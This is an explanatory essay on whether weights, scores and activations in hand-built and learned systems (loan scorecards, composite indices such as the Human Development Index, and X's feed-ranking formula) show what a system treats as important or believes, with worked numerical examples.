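# When a model component can be said to treat something as important or to believe it: hand-built and learned components compared

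## What does it mean to say that a component treats something as important, or believes it?

People who build, sell, regulate and study computer systems often describe them in words made for minds. An engineer remarks that a scoring rule cares about late payments, a statistician that a regression treats age as important, a researcher that a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) believes a sentence is true. Whether such a description is justified depends on what the speaker is claiming, and the same words can carry quite different claims. A very small example shows this. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with the formula

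S = 40 − 6 × (late payments) + 0.5 × (years at address)

and lends to anyone who scores 35 or more. An applicant with one late payment and eight years at the same address scores 40 − 6 + 4 = 38 and gets the loan. With two late payments the same applicant scores 32 and does not. Somebody at the lender sums this up: "the system treats late payments as important."

She may mean that whoever wrote the formula wanted late payments to count heavily. This is the design claim, and it is about that person's purposes. She may instead mean that late payments make a large difference to the scores. This is the effect claim, and it concerns the formula together with the people who actually apply. Or she may mean that the system itself regards late payments as serious, in something like the way a cautious loan officer does. This is the attitude claim. One of these claims can be true of a formula when another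 is false, whereas a human loan officer's purposes, decisions and opinions tend to go together, so there is rarely any need to choose between them.

Suppose the lender advertises only to people with exactly two late payments. Three of them apply, having lived at their addresses for ten, four and six years, and they score 33, 30 and 31. The late payments take twelve points off each score, so every difference between the scores comes from the address term. The design claim is still true, because the author of the formula wanted late payments to count heavily, but the effect claim is false among these applicants.

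"Effect on the output" here means how much the score or decision varies with an input over the cases the system actually handles (how best to measure importance is a further question). The twelve points are the reason all three applicants failed, since without them the scores would have been 45, 42 and 43. But that compares them with applicants who have clean records, and this lender never gets any. An input can also affect the output more than anyone intended. If the author meant to type 0.6 and typed 6, late payments may dominate the scores of an ordinary mix of applicants.

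American lending rules contain something close to the effect claim. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, and *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes acceptable ways to choose them when the decision was based on a score. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For example, an applicant might get −18 points for three late payments and +1 for two years at an address. If the average applicant gets −6 for one late payment and +4 for eight years at an address, the shortfalls are 12 and 3, and the lender cites late payments. If every applicant has three late payments, the shortfall on that factor is zero and the lender cites length of residence, even though the formula and its author's intentions are the same.

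Even if the design claim and the effect claim are both true, it does not follow that the system has an attitude to late payments. The lender could print the formula on a card and have a clerk add up the points by hand. The purpose and the spread of scores would be the same, but few people would say the card has a view about late payments. That doesn't make the attitude claim false, either of the card or of more complicated systems. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that even a thermostat could have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. He gave the thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, while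 granting that anyone can understand a thermostat without them.

McCarthy expected the beliefs people ascribe to a program to be close to the structure its designer had in mind, so evidence for a design claim may be a clue to a good ascription, though not proof of one. He also wanted to say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because saying so might help with the repair. On his view, then, an attitude claim can hold even when the thermostat's state has no effect on the heating.

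### Features, weights, activations and training

Late payments and years at address are the *features*, or input variables, of the loan score. Its *weights*, −6 and 0.5, each multiply an input before the results are added. The 40 is the *bias*, a starting value that has nothing to do with prejudice. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a *linear model* as one that assigns one weight per feature, together with a bias, and the loan score fits that definition. Each further late payment lowers every applicant's score by six points, however long they have lived at their address. Statisticians who fit such a model to data usually call the weights coefficients. A weight here is only a multiplier, although in ordinary speech giving something weight means thinking it important.

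A *neural network* chains many such sums together. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then passes the total through a fixed curve. The results become the inputs to the next layer of units, and so on until the last layer gives the output. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Without the curve, the chained sums would reduce to a single linear model. Even the small example in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), with three inputs, one hidden layer of four units and two outputs, has 26 weights and biases.

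An *activation* is the value a unit computes for one particular input. In Google's worked example, a unit's total is −2.0. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, turns this into about 0.12, which is passed to the next layer. To score a loan applicant, for example, a unit might add −1 × (late payments) to 0.1 × (years at address). An applicant with three late payments and ten years at an address gives a total of −2.0 and an activation of about 0.12, while one with no late payments and ten years gives 1.0 and about 0.73. The weights, −1 and 0.1, are the same for both applicants, but the activations differ. So a remark about what a network "believes about this applicant" refers to its activations, while a remark about what it "treats as important" in general refers, at least in the first instance, to its weights and how they act across many applicants.

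*Training* sets the weights. Suppose the lender has records of past borrowers and whether they repaid. A program starts with arbitrary weights, computes a prediction for each borrower, and compares it with what happened. The *loss* measures how far the prediction was from the outcome. One common loss is the squared difference, which is 0.49 if the model gave a borrower a 0.7 chance of repaying and the borrower defaulted (counted as 0). The program then works backwards through the network to find which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, changes them all slightly, and repeats the cycle many times.

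Some systems are trained without recorded right answers, using a *reward*, a number that scores how well the system did. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, used a steering network trained this way over 20 million simulated steps. The reward was higher the closer the tractor kept to its path, and dropped by one point if the tractor strayed by more than two metres. Whether training uses answers or rewards, people choose its goal but not the individual weights it produces.

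### Who set the numbers

Each of the three claims can be made about an engineered or a learned component. A person chose the rule or numbers in an *engineered* component, while the numbers in a *learned* component came from fitting to data or reward. The loan score could be either. Open Risk Manual's *Expert Scorecards*, a reference page on risk modelling, notes that experts rather than statistical procedures produce many of the scorecards in use, and recommends separate names for the two kinds. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter in the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for its bank examiners, describes the usual statistical method in text dating from March 2007. A modeler collects a sample, normally at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, looks for the characteristics that separate good accounts from bad, and uses multivariate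 statistics to assign points to them. Time at present address is a common characteristic. The finished scorecard adds up points just as the hand-written formula does, so nobody can tell from the −6 alone whether a person chose it or it was fitted to data.

Whether a number was picked by hand or learned affects what we can claim about its designers' intentions. If a credit manager picked −6, we can ask her why she didn't pick −3. If a fitting procedure produced −6, no one intended that number, though people did choose to offer late payments as a candidate feature, pick the sample and decide what the model should predict. In that case, the designers may have wanted late payments to count, but they didn't intend them to count this much.

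Learned components are rarely used without parts that people set. As the FDIC describes credit scoring, the bank defines a bad account (typically one that is 90 days delinquent), modelers use judgment to choose methods and characteristics, and management sets the cut-off score below which the bank refuses credit. Google likewise says that for classifiers in general, a human rather than training sets the threshold that turns a predicted probability into a yes or a no. A loan system with fitted points and a hand-picked cut-off of 35 is therefore *mixed*.

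Larger systems follow the same pattern. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray describe how social media platforms rank posts: learned models predict the probabilities that a user will like, comment on or share a post, and a formula combines them in a weighted sum. They say this is apparently standard practice among the major news and social media recommenders that have published information. The weights in the sum may be set by hand, though on some platforms an algorithm chooses them. Products built on language models mix their parts differently. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts the learned weights as part of the model, but places the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request) and any database the product searches in the surrounding system. The claim that most deployed systems are mixed is an inference from examples like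 these, not the result of a count. The inference is fairly safe, because a prediction has no effect until somebody decides what the system should do at which values.

The claim that "the system treats X as important" may therefore need to be split into claims about the system's parts before anyone can assess it. If the loan system refuses too many people, the fault might be in the fitted points or in the cut-off, and different people are responsible for each.

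Lending law classifies credit scoring systems by where their numbers come from and how they are maintained. Under the definitions that the CFPB publishes, a system is "empirically derived" only if it is based on data about creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, has been validated by accepted statistical methods, and is regularly revalidated by the lender. Any other system is "judgmental", including a formula with hand-picked numbers that a computer applies without any discretion. An empirically derived system may use an applicant's age as a predictive factor, provided that age does not count against elderly applicants, whereas a judgmental system may consider age only to determine some pertinent element of creditworthiness.

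A few components fit neither definition. Oksanen asked two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to write the weights of a 253-parameter steering network directly, given a plain-language specification and a small number of simulated trials. Starting from all zeros, both produced working controllers, which went on to steer a real tractor. No person chose the weights and no numerical optimiser fitted them, although the simulated trials provided some feedback. The human engineer stated the goal and the limits and, as Oksanen notes, may not know what any single weight means. A design claim about the controller's purpose is therefore easy to support, but there is no obvious person whose intention a design claim about a single weight would describe.

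### Representation, belief and the evidence for each claim

The attitude claim needs two more terms. A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. When the lender's computer holds the number 2 in the field for late payments, that number stands for a fact about the applicant, and it is wrong if the true figure is 1. The number may stand for this only because the lender's staff labelled the field that way. Philosophers call meaning that comes entirely from a state's designers or users *derived content*. The −6 affects every score, but it is not obvious that it stands for anything, such as the statement that late payments predict default. A system can act in line with a statement without containing any state that represents it.

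A working definition of *belief* is a representation of how things are that guides what the system does. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants for the sake of argument that language models have representations, but points out that this does not yet give them beliefs, since imagining also represents things. Unlike an imagining, a belief is defective whenever it is false, even if it is helpful. The loan system's stored 2 seems to meet the working definition, since it is supposed to be accurate and it lowers the score. Some readers will conclude that the system has a modest belief about the applicant, and others that belief requires more than this definition does.

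Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. To check a design claim, one reads specifications, minutes and correspondence, or asks the people involved. Running the formula on a million applicants would not reveal that the 6 was a typing error. To check an effect claim, one needs the rule and a record of the applicants it was applied to, and the author's account of her purposes, however sincere, is no substitute for either. If the rule has only two features, anyone can calculate its effects on paper, but with a neural network one generally has to run it on many cases and see how the output changes.

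Researchers disagree about what would support the claim that a component believes something or treats it as important. One approach is to look for a suitable internal state. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria that a state should meet before it is fruitful to call it a belief, and allows that language models may have no state that meets them. Another approach is to look at behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable language models are coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well, which was not always true of early models. The paper leaves open whether predictive success is enough, and a sceptic could, as it acknowledges, accept all of its results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

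## What does a hand-set weight say about importance?

In the lender's formula, twelve extra years at an address exactly offset one late payment for every applicant. This *trade-off rate* of twelve is the ratio of the two features' weights, 6 ÷ 0.5, so anyone who has the formula can calculate it without seeing any applications. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) treats such rates as expressing what a person values, since they define how much she must gain on one objective to compensate for doing worse on another. Anyone who sets two weights in a sum also sets a trade-off rate, even if she never thinks about it. If the credit manager is surprised that twelve extra years at an address offset a late payment, the formula does not express her view.

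We can learn much less from the size of a single weight. Suppose the lender starts recording time at an address in months and changes the 0.5 to about 0.042 to match. Every applicant gets the same score and decision as before, but the weight on late payments goes from 12 times the weight on address to 144 times. The trade-off is also unchanged, since 144 months are 12 years. The lender could also multiply the starting 40, the cut-off of 35 and both weights by ten without changing who gets a loan. This is why published lists of weights, including those for social media feeds, are hard to interpret without their units.

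Multiplying each weight by the range of its input gives a comparison that does not depend on the units. If applicants have between zero and four late payments, and between zero and forty years at their address, late payments can move a score by up to 24 points and address by up to 20. These effects are nearly equal, even though the weights differ by a factor of twelve. Developers of published indices often build this step in by rescaling each input so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 (min-max normalisation) before they attach the weights.

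### Weights and ranges

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ in several ways, have long insisted on this point about ranges. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, distinguish two questions an analyst might ask a client. The first is how much she prefers one measure to another. They call the answers importance weights, and say that the question is inadequately defined and that such weights have no mathematical definition. The second is how much she would value moving one measure from its worst level to its best, compared with doing the same for another measure. The answers are *swing weights*. They quote a version of the second question from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook, in which the client imagines an option at the worst level on every measure and says which improvements she would rather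 have. If the gap between a measure's worst and best levels narrows, its swing weight should fall.

Suppose someone has two job offers. Job A pays $60,400 a year with a 60-minute commute each way, and job B pays $60,000 with a 15-minute commute each way. She feels that salary matters more than commuting, so she gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. On each measure she gives the better job 10 and the worse job 0. Job A scores 7 and job B scores 3, so she takes job A and spends an extra hour and a half travelling every working day for an extra $400 a year. On these scales, her weights make a minute of commuting each way worth less than $4 a year, a figure she would surely have rejected if asked.

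Now a third offer arrives, with a salary of $50,000 and a 60-minute commute. She would never take it, but it makes the salary scale span $10,400 instead of $400, and job B's salary now scores 9.6 instead of 0. With the same weights, job B beats job A by 9.7 to 7, which reverses her choice between them. The price of a minute of commuting has also risen, to about $99 of salary a year.

The remedy is to change the weight in proportion to the range. If she chose 0.7 and 0.3 with the wider range of salaries in mind, then for the original two offers she should multiply the 0.7 by 400/10,400. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives salary 0.08 and commuting 0.92, and job B wins comfortably.

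People are bad at making this correction. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collects experiments on how far people adjust their weights, several of which used an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. One found an average of 0.34. Another found 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 when they gave swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they judged trade-offs. Such partial corrections may not be enough. In Monat's example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each, then chooses between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Without any correction, the cheapest car wins, although it is no better than the others on anything else. The full correction lowers the weight on price to 0.18, and the most expensive car, which is the best on everything else,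 wins easily. With a correction of 0.62, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.1 to 4.9.

Unlike the textbooks, Monat thinks people should keep their importance weights and fix the ends of each scale from their own experience, regardless of which options are available. A television buyer might score a price of $6,000 as 0 and $4,000 as 10, and the three sets in the shop would then score close together. This dispute seems to be more about how best to elicit weights than about what weights are. On Monat's scheme a weight still depends on a range, but the range doesn't change when options are added or removed. Either way, "I gave salary 70%" is weak evidence about what a person would trade for salary until we know which salaries she had in mind.

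### The dean's three indicators

Even when the ranges are settled, the weights alone do not determine how much each input affects the scores, because an input that runs from 0 to 1 may have nearly all its values close to 0.5, and inputs may rise and fall together. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, illustrate both problems with a university dean who evaluates her staff on publications, on teaching, and on office hours and administrative work. She wants the three to be equally important, so she scores staff by their plain average. She checks whether this worked by computing the squared correlation between each indicator and the score, which is the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line relation with that indicator accounts for.

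Suppose first that the indicators are uncorrelated, but that staff differ far more in publications, which have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 7, than in teaching or administration, which each have a variance of 1. The variances of uncorrelated inputs add up, so publications account for 7/9 (0.778) of the variation in scores, and the other two indicators account for 1/9 (0.111) each. The paper prints 0.016 for these two, which must be a slip, because its own general formula gives 1/9 and the three shares have to sum to 1. The dean can correct for the unequal variances by dividing each indicator by its standard deviation (the square root of its variance) before she averages them.

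This does not help if the indicators are correlated. Suppose all three now have a variance of 1, and teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other but none with publications. The squared correlations with the score are then 0.227 for publications and 0.657 for each of the others. The paper imagines that a researcher on the staff might complain that the dean values teaching about three times as much as publications.

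The researcher's complaint is fair as a description of who ends up at the top of the dean's list, but wrong if it means that a given improvement in research earns less credit than the same improvement in teaching. One more unit of publications still raises a score by exactly as much as one more unit of teaching. Teaching has the higher figure because people who score well on it tend to score well on administration too, and administration also counts.

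Paruolo and his co-authors propose a general measure of importance, which they call the *main effect*. To find the main effect of teaching, take all the staff with the same teaching score and average their overall scores, then do this for every level of teaching. The variance of these averages, divided by the variance of all the overall scores, is the main effect:

main effect of x = Var(average score given x) ÷ Var(score)

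The main effect of x equals the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if x were the same for everyone in the comparison. If the averages lie on a straight line, it is the squared correlation, but it also works when they follow a curve. When inputs are correlated, their main effects can add up to more than 1, as they do in the dean's second case, because some variation counts towards both teaching and administration.

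Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, offer a way to separate the overlap. They predict an input from all the other inputs, keep only the part that the prediction misses, and measure how much of the variation in the score goes with that part. In the dean's second case, this method splits teaching's 0.657 into 0.116 that belongs to teaching alone and 0.541 that comes from its correlation with administration. All of the 0.227 for publications belongs to publications alone. Teaching is therefore equal to publications by the trade-off rate, about three times as important by the main effect, and about half as important by the part that belongs to each alone. All three comparisons are correct, so the claim that the dean's formula "treats teaching as important" is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies the measure.

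### Main effects in published indices

The same thing happens in indices that governments and universities follow. Paruolo and his co-authors computed main effects for several *composite indicators*, scores that combine many statistics about a country or an institution into one number. The table gives their results for the United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index, using the 142 countries with complete data, and for the Times Higher Education Supplement's 2008 university ranking. The last column divides each main effect by the total for its index, for comparison with the weight.

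| Index and input | Weight | Main effect | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human Development Index** | | | |
| Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 | 25% |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 | 24% |
| Enrolment in education | 11% | 0.81 | 25% |
| GDP per person | 33% | 0.84 | 26% |
| **Times Higher ranking** | | | |
| Opinion of academics | 40% | 0.81 | 36% |
| Opinion of recruiters | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
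| Staff per student | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
| Citations per staff member | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |
| International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |

In the development index, enrolment has a third of the weight of life expectancy but about the same main effect. Countries where people live long also tend to be rich and to have high enrolment and literacy, so each of the four inputs ranks the countries in roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues describe the weights in such cases as "little more than cosmetic". They also wonder whether the developers chose unequal weights to make the inputs equally important, as measured by main effect, but the index's documentation doesn't state this aim.

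In the Times Higher ranking the inputs are much less correlated, and the weights matter more. Even so, the opinions of academics and recruiters together account for about 60% of the total, though their combined weight is 50%, and the share of the number of staff per student, meant to represent teaching, is less than half its weight. The ranking from Shanghai's Jiao Tong University, also from 2008, has six indicators, each weighted at 10% or 20%. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, find that their shares range only from 15% to 19%, so the difference between heavy and light indicators almost disappears.

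Negative correlations between components can make the gap between weights and main effects even larger. The Sustainable Society Index gives its components on sustainable use of resources and on a "sustainable world" a weight of 2/7 each. The main effect of the first is around two-thirds and that of the second around a tenth, because countries that do well on some components tend to do badly on others. Equal weights can also go with similar main effects. The 2010 Human Development Index gives equal weight to health, education and income, and their main effects are 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90.

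### Choosing weights to match the stated importance

A developer who sees such results might try to choose weights that produce the main effects she intended. If the relations are linear, she can do this by solving a set of linear equations, one for each input, using the variances and correlations in the data. Paruolo and colleagues call this the inverse problem and show that it has exactly one solution when the weights must sum to 1. In the dean's second case, equal main effects require weights of about 0.46 on publications and 0.27 on each of the other two. With those weights, one unit of publications would make up for 1.7 units of teaching. The dean can't have both equal trade-offs and equal main effects, so she has to decide which she meant by "equally important".

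Often the weights that would give each input its stated importance include negative ones, which no developer would publish. If a score has two inputs with a correlation of 0.7, the second has a squared correlation of 0.49 with the score even when its weight is zero, because it moves with the first. To make it a quarter as important as the first, the developer would have to give it a negative weight, so a country would lose points by improving on it. Paruolo and his co-authors looked for weights that would produce the stated importance in five indices. In four of them, including the 2009 development index and both university rankings, the only solution included negative weights.

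Becker and colleagues found the same problem in the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage their oil, gas and mining. The developers consider reporting practices twice as important as each of the other three components and give them a weight of 0.4, but reporting practices' share of the main effects is only 0.30. Raising that share to 0.4 would take a weight of 1.30 on reporting practices and −0.46 on safeguards and quality controls. When the researchers ruled out negative weights, they could raise the share only to 0.37, which required putting nearly all the weight on reporting practices and moved South Africa down 31 places.

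Their work on the Good Country Index, which combines seven equally weighted components, shows that an input's main effect can differ greatly from its weight in the formula. International peace and security has a weight of 1/7 but a share of only 0.017, because it is negatively correlated with the other six components. When the researchers looked for better non-negative weights, they gave culture a weight of zero or close to it, yet its share was still 0.159, slightly more than a seventh. Under those weights, a country could double its culture score and hardly change its overall score. Main effects show which inputs are associated with high scores among the cases studied, but a country that wants to raise its score also needs to know the weights.

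Becker and his co-authors name unequal variances and correlations as reasons why an input's weight can differ from its importance. Even without either, the two match only if the weights are also equal. For uncorrelated inputs, the main effect is proportional to the variance times the square of the weight, so with equal variances, weights of 2 and 1 produce main effects in the ratio 4 to 1. (The squaring comes from measuring importance by variance. If we used standard deviations instead, the ratio would be 2 to 1, like the weights.) Weight and importance can still match when inputs are correlated, if the weights and variances are equal and the correlations are about the same for every pair of inputs, which is roughly true of the 2010 development index. Where correlations are weak, a developer can usually correct a mismatch by changing the weights. The Water Retention Index, which rates how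 well European river basins hold water, gives five inputs equal weights, but their shares of importance run from 0.10 to 0.31. Becker and his co-authors made all five shares equal with positive weights between 0.10 and 0.29.

Another solution is to stop adding up indicator scores. Saltelli and colleagues describe a rule, dating back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, that compares countries two at a time. The country that does better on an indicator gets that indicator's full weight, however small the difference. In their example, solid waste has a weight of 1/3 and four other indicators have 1/6 each. Country A beats country B on waste, income disparity and crime, so it wins by 2/3 to 1/3, although B's GDP is almost twice as high. They argue that weights under this rule really do measure importance. Units and ranges do stop mattering, and there is no trade-off rate, because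 no amount of extra GDP would earn B more than 1/6. However, correlations can still matter, because two indicators that always favour the same country act as one indicator with their combined weight.

### Weights as value judgements

The dean might object that by weighting the indicators equally she meant that a unit of publications is worth as much as a unit of teaching, and that no fact about how her staff vary could show she is wrong. If the university hired a few extremely prolific researchers, the main effect of publications would go up, but her view of what publications are worth would stay the same.

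This seems right, though incomplete, and the critics largely accept it. Paruolo and colleagues describe both the choice of dimensions in the development index and their equal weighting as normative, meaning that they depend on a system of values. They conclude that the Shanghai ranking is more consistent with its declared targets than the Times Higher ranking, but they set aside the two rankings' values, "about which no statistical inference can be made". They also point out that weights derived from the variances in the data by principal component analysis do not reflect such values at all. They object that developers present weights as measures of importance, and users take them that way, when the weights in a sum measure something else.

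So the defence depends on what the developers claimed. *Step 5*, Kovacic's training slides from the European Commission's research centre, lists both relative importance and trade-offs among the meanings of a weight. A developer who has said "we think this much income compensates for this much lost life expectancy" has made a judgement that variance can't refute. One who announces that teaching makes up 20% of a ranking leads readers to expect it to make about that much difference to the results, and a share of 9% is good evidence against her claim. Many developers have probably not chosen between these two meanings. In one common method, experts divide 100 tokens among the indicators according to their importance, and the experiments on ranges suggest that people who answer questions like that often aren't thinking about trade-offs. The resulting weights may therefore not express the value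 judgement later used to defend them.

This defence helps the credit manager less than it helps the dean. She may well dislike unreliability for its own sake, but she presumably chose −6 mainly because she expected people with late payments to default more often. The lender's repayment records could prove this prediction wrong.

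## What do published feed-ranking weights show about a platform's priorities?

The credit manager chose −6 mainly as a prediction. In the social media feeds described earlier, learned models make the predictions, and the weights determine how much each one counts. The best-documented example is "For You", the default feed on X (formerly Twitter). It adds up the weighted probabilities that a particular viewer will like a post, reply to it, report it, or respond in other ways. Posts with higher totals generally appear higher in the feed.

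Twitter first published these weights in 2023, when it released much of its source code. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who analysed the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called it the first time a major platform had published such a formula. He noted that the weights weren't in the code itself, because the company changes them too often. X published a new set in August 2026. The table shows some of the weights from each year. The 2023 figures come from *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an explanatory website that reproduces them, and the 2026 figures come from *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's article. A dash means the list has no weight for that action.

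| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (retweet) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | – |
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 |
| "Not interested" (in 2023, also muting the author) | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

A large weight in a feed-ranking formula may reflect how rare an action is rather than how much the company wants it. Twitter's documentation explains that some actions are much more common than others, and that the weights were originally set to make each action contribute "a near-equal amount to the score" on average. The website *Engagement Weight Calculator* quotes this explanation but still treats the weights as a list of what the company wants. It equates one reply that the author engages with to 150 likes, and calls this ratio "the business model".

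### Weights that correct for rarity

Under that scheme, a weight mainly reflects how rare an action is. Suppose the model gives the average post a 13.5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. With a weight of 0.5 on likes and 13.5 on replies, each action contributes 0.0675 to the average score. The weight on replies is 27 times as large because likes are 27 times as common. If people started replying twice as often, the same policy would halve the weight on replies, even though the company valued a reply as much as before.

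Twitter added that it had since adjusted the weights from time to time to improve "platform metrics", so rarity doesn't fully explain them. The 2026 weights seem to be a similar mixture. *X published the real rules of reach* cites a comment in the code, according to which the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another article on the August code, also reports the point about frequency. We would need the average predicted probability of each action to separate the two influences, and a list of weights doesn't include it.

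Correcting the weights for rarity also changes what the score means. If each weight were the value of an action to the company, the total would be the expected value of showing the post, and there would be no reason to raise the weights on rare actions, because the probabilities already account for rarity. Similarly, an insurer does not put a higher value on a house because fires are uncommon. Rare actions plausibly tend to take more effort, which makes them better evidence of what the viewer thinks of the post. That might justify giving replies more weight than likes, but it gives no particular support to a ratio of 27.

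Terms that contribute equally to the score on average can still affect the ranking differently. If every post had the same predicted chance of a reply, the reply term would not affect their order, just as late payments did not affect the order of applicants who all had two. The term with the largest weight also may not contribute the most to a single post's score. *Engagement Weight Calculator* gives the example of an invented post with a 15% chance of a meaningful click, weighted 11, and a 1% chance of a reply that the author engages with, weighted 75. The click adds 1.65 to the score and the reply adds 0.75.

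### What X removed in 2026 and what it kept

The current feed uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. In documentation dated May 2026, X (2026) said it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". But in the same document, X defines the final score as a weighted sum of predicted probabilities, with positive weights on actions such as likes and negative weights on actions such as reports.

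These statements are compatible, because features are inputs to the model and these weights apply to its outputs. X's engineers no longer design measures of a post's relevance by hand, because the model learns relevance from what the viewer has liked, replied to and shared. But the model's predictions don't supply the weights for the weighted sum, so the claim about features gives no reason to think that X has stopped choosing what the feed promotes. The January and May releases showed that the weights existed but left out their values, as PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* (2026) and *X just open sourced its algorithm* noted at the time. The August release included the values.

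Other hand-set numbers apply after the sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five adjustments, one of which multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author. Another reduces the scores of an author's later posts in the same batch, so that the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%. A third adjustment gives one post from a small account a chance to move up to around fifteenth place. These rules show more than the weight on a like does about how much X favours variety or new authors.

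### Does one report cancel 468 likes?

When the August weights came out, many people divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. In a widely discussed X thread, *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, Malk warned that a single report "can destroy your entire post".

To test this, suppose the model gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The contributions to the score are:

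- like: 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05
- reply: 0.01 × 5 = 0.05
- report: 0.0001 × (−234) = −0.0234

The total is 0.0766. A report has by far the largest weight of the three, but here its contribution is less than half the size of the like's. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not counts of what other people have done. The report term is therefore in the sum even though nobody has reported the post yet, and the number of likes would not be in it even if 468 people had liked the post.

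The ratio of 468 is the correct trade-off rate between the probability of a report and the probability of a like. A 1-in-468 chance that a viewer will report the post offsets a certainty that the same viewer will like it. Each viewer can like a post only once, so no viewer's score ever contains 468 likes for a report to cancel.

A more charitable reading takes the claim to be about totals over many viewers. If the predictions are accurate, 10,000 viewers like this one should produce about 1,000 likes and one report. The likes add 500 points and the report subtracts 234, as much as 468 likes add. However, X ranks posts separately for each viewer and does not use this total. Suppose the model improved until it could tell exactly which of the 10,000 would report the post. The post's score for that person would fall to about −234, and the post would lose that one viewer. Its score for everyone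 else would rise slightly, because they would no longer carry any risk of a report.

Real reports could still do harm by affecting later training of the model or triggering moderation by other systems, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against concluding that coordinated reporting has no effect. But dividing one weight by another doesn't give the size of any such effect. *Engagement Weight Calculator* also makes this mistake when it calculates from the 2023 weights that a post needs 738 likes to overcome one report.

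Small weights can mislead people as much as large ones. In August X gave a weight of 0 to whether a viewer lingers on a post, but it still counted attention by giving each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004. If the model predicts ten seconds of viewing and the prediction enters the sum in seconds, viewing time adds 0.04 to the post's score, nearly as much as a 10% chance of a like.

### Whose priorities, and for what purpose?

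A published weight may not reflect the priorities of the people now running the platform. The first weights that Twitter released in 2023, under Elon Musk, gave a like more weight than a retweet. According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, the company's engineers then said that these weights dated from Jack Dorsey's time as chief executive, and replaced them with ones that gave a retweet more weight than a like.

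Later changes to the weight on "not interested" look more like adjustments of a dial than a series of judgements about how bad that response is. Mick, who reads each release with the help of the language model Claude, gives the weight in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* as −43.2 in August 2026, −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, with each change exactly 10%. By early December it had reached −55.72, and Mick told his readers that "not interested" now lowers a post's score more. That is true relative to copying a link, whose weight was still 20. But the weight on a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708 since August, so a given probability of "not interested" offset 86 times that probability of a like in August and only 79 times in December. (The notorious ratio of 468 for reports had fallen to about 330, although the weight on reports hadn't changed.) Anyone who claims that X has become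 stricter about unwanted posts therefore needs to specify which other response they are using for comparison.

Even a deliberately set weight may reflect a means rather than an end. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that platforms rank posts by predicted engagement because it keeps users coming back. In experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently stay more active in the long run than people with chronological ones. On this account, a high weight on replies may show only that the company expects replies to go with retention. X also seems to distinguish between replies. Mick reports that X labels posts that bait people into replying and that, according to X's description of the label, predicted replies won't count towards those posts' ranking. He could not confirm that X had switched this rule on. If it has, the reply weight overstates how much X wants replies as such.

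### From score to reach

Narayanan found that Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. He argued that it would be "completely incorrect" to conclude that these posts reached two to four times as many people. The actual increase could be smaller or larger, depending on the user and the post, and only Twitter could know its size, if it had run experiments.

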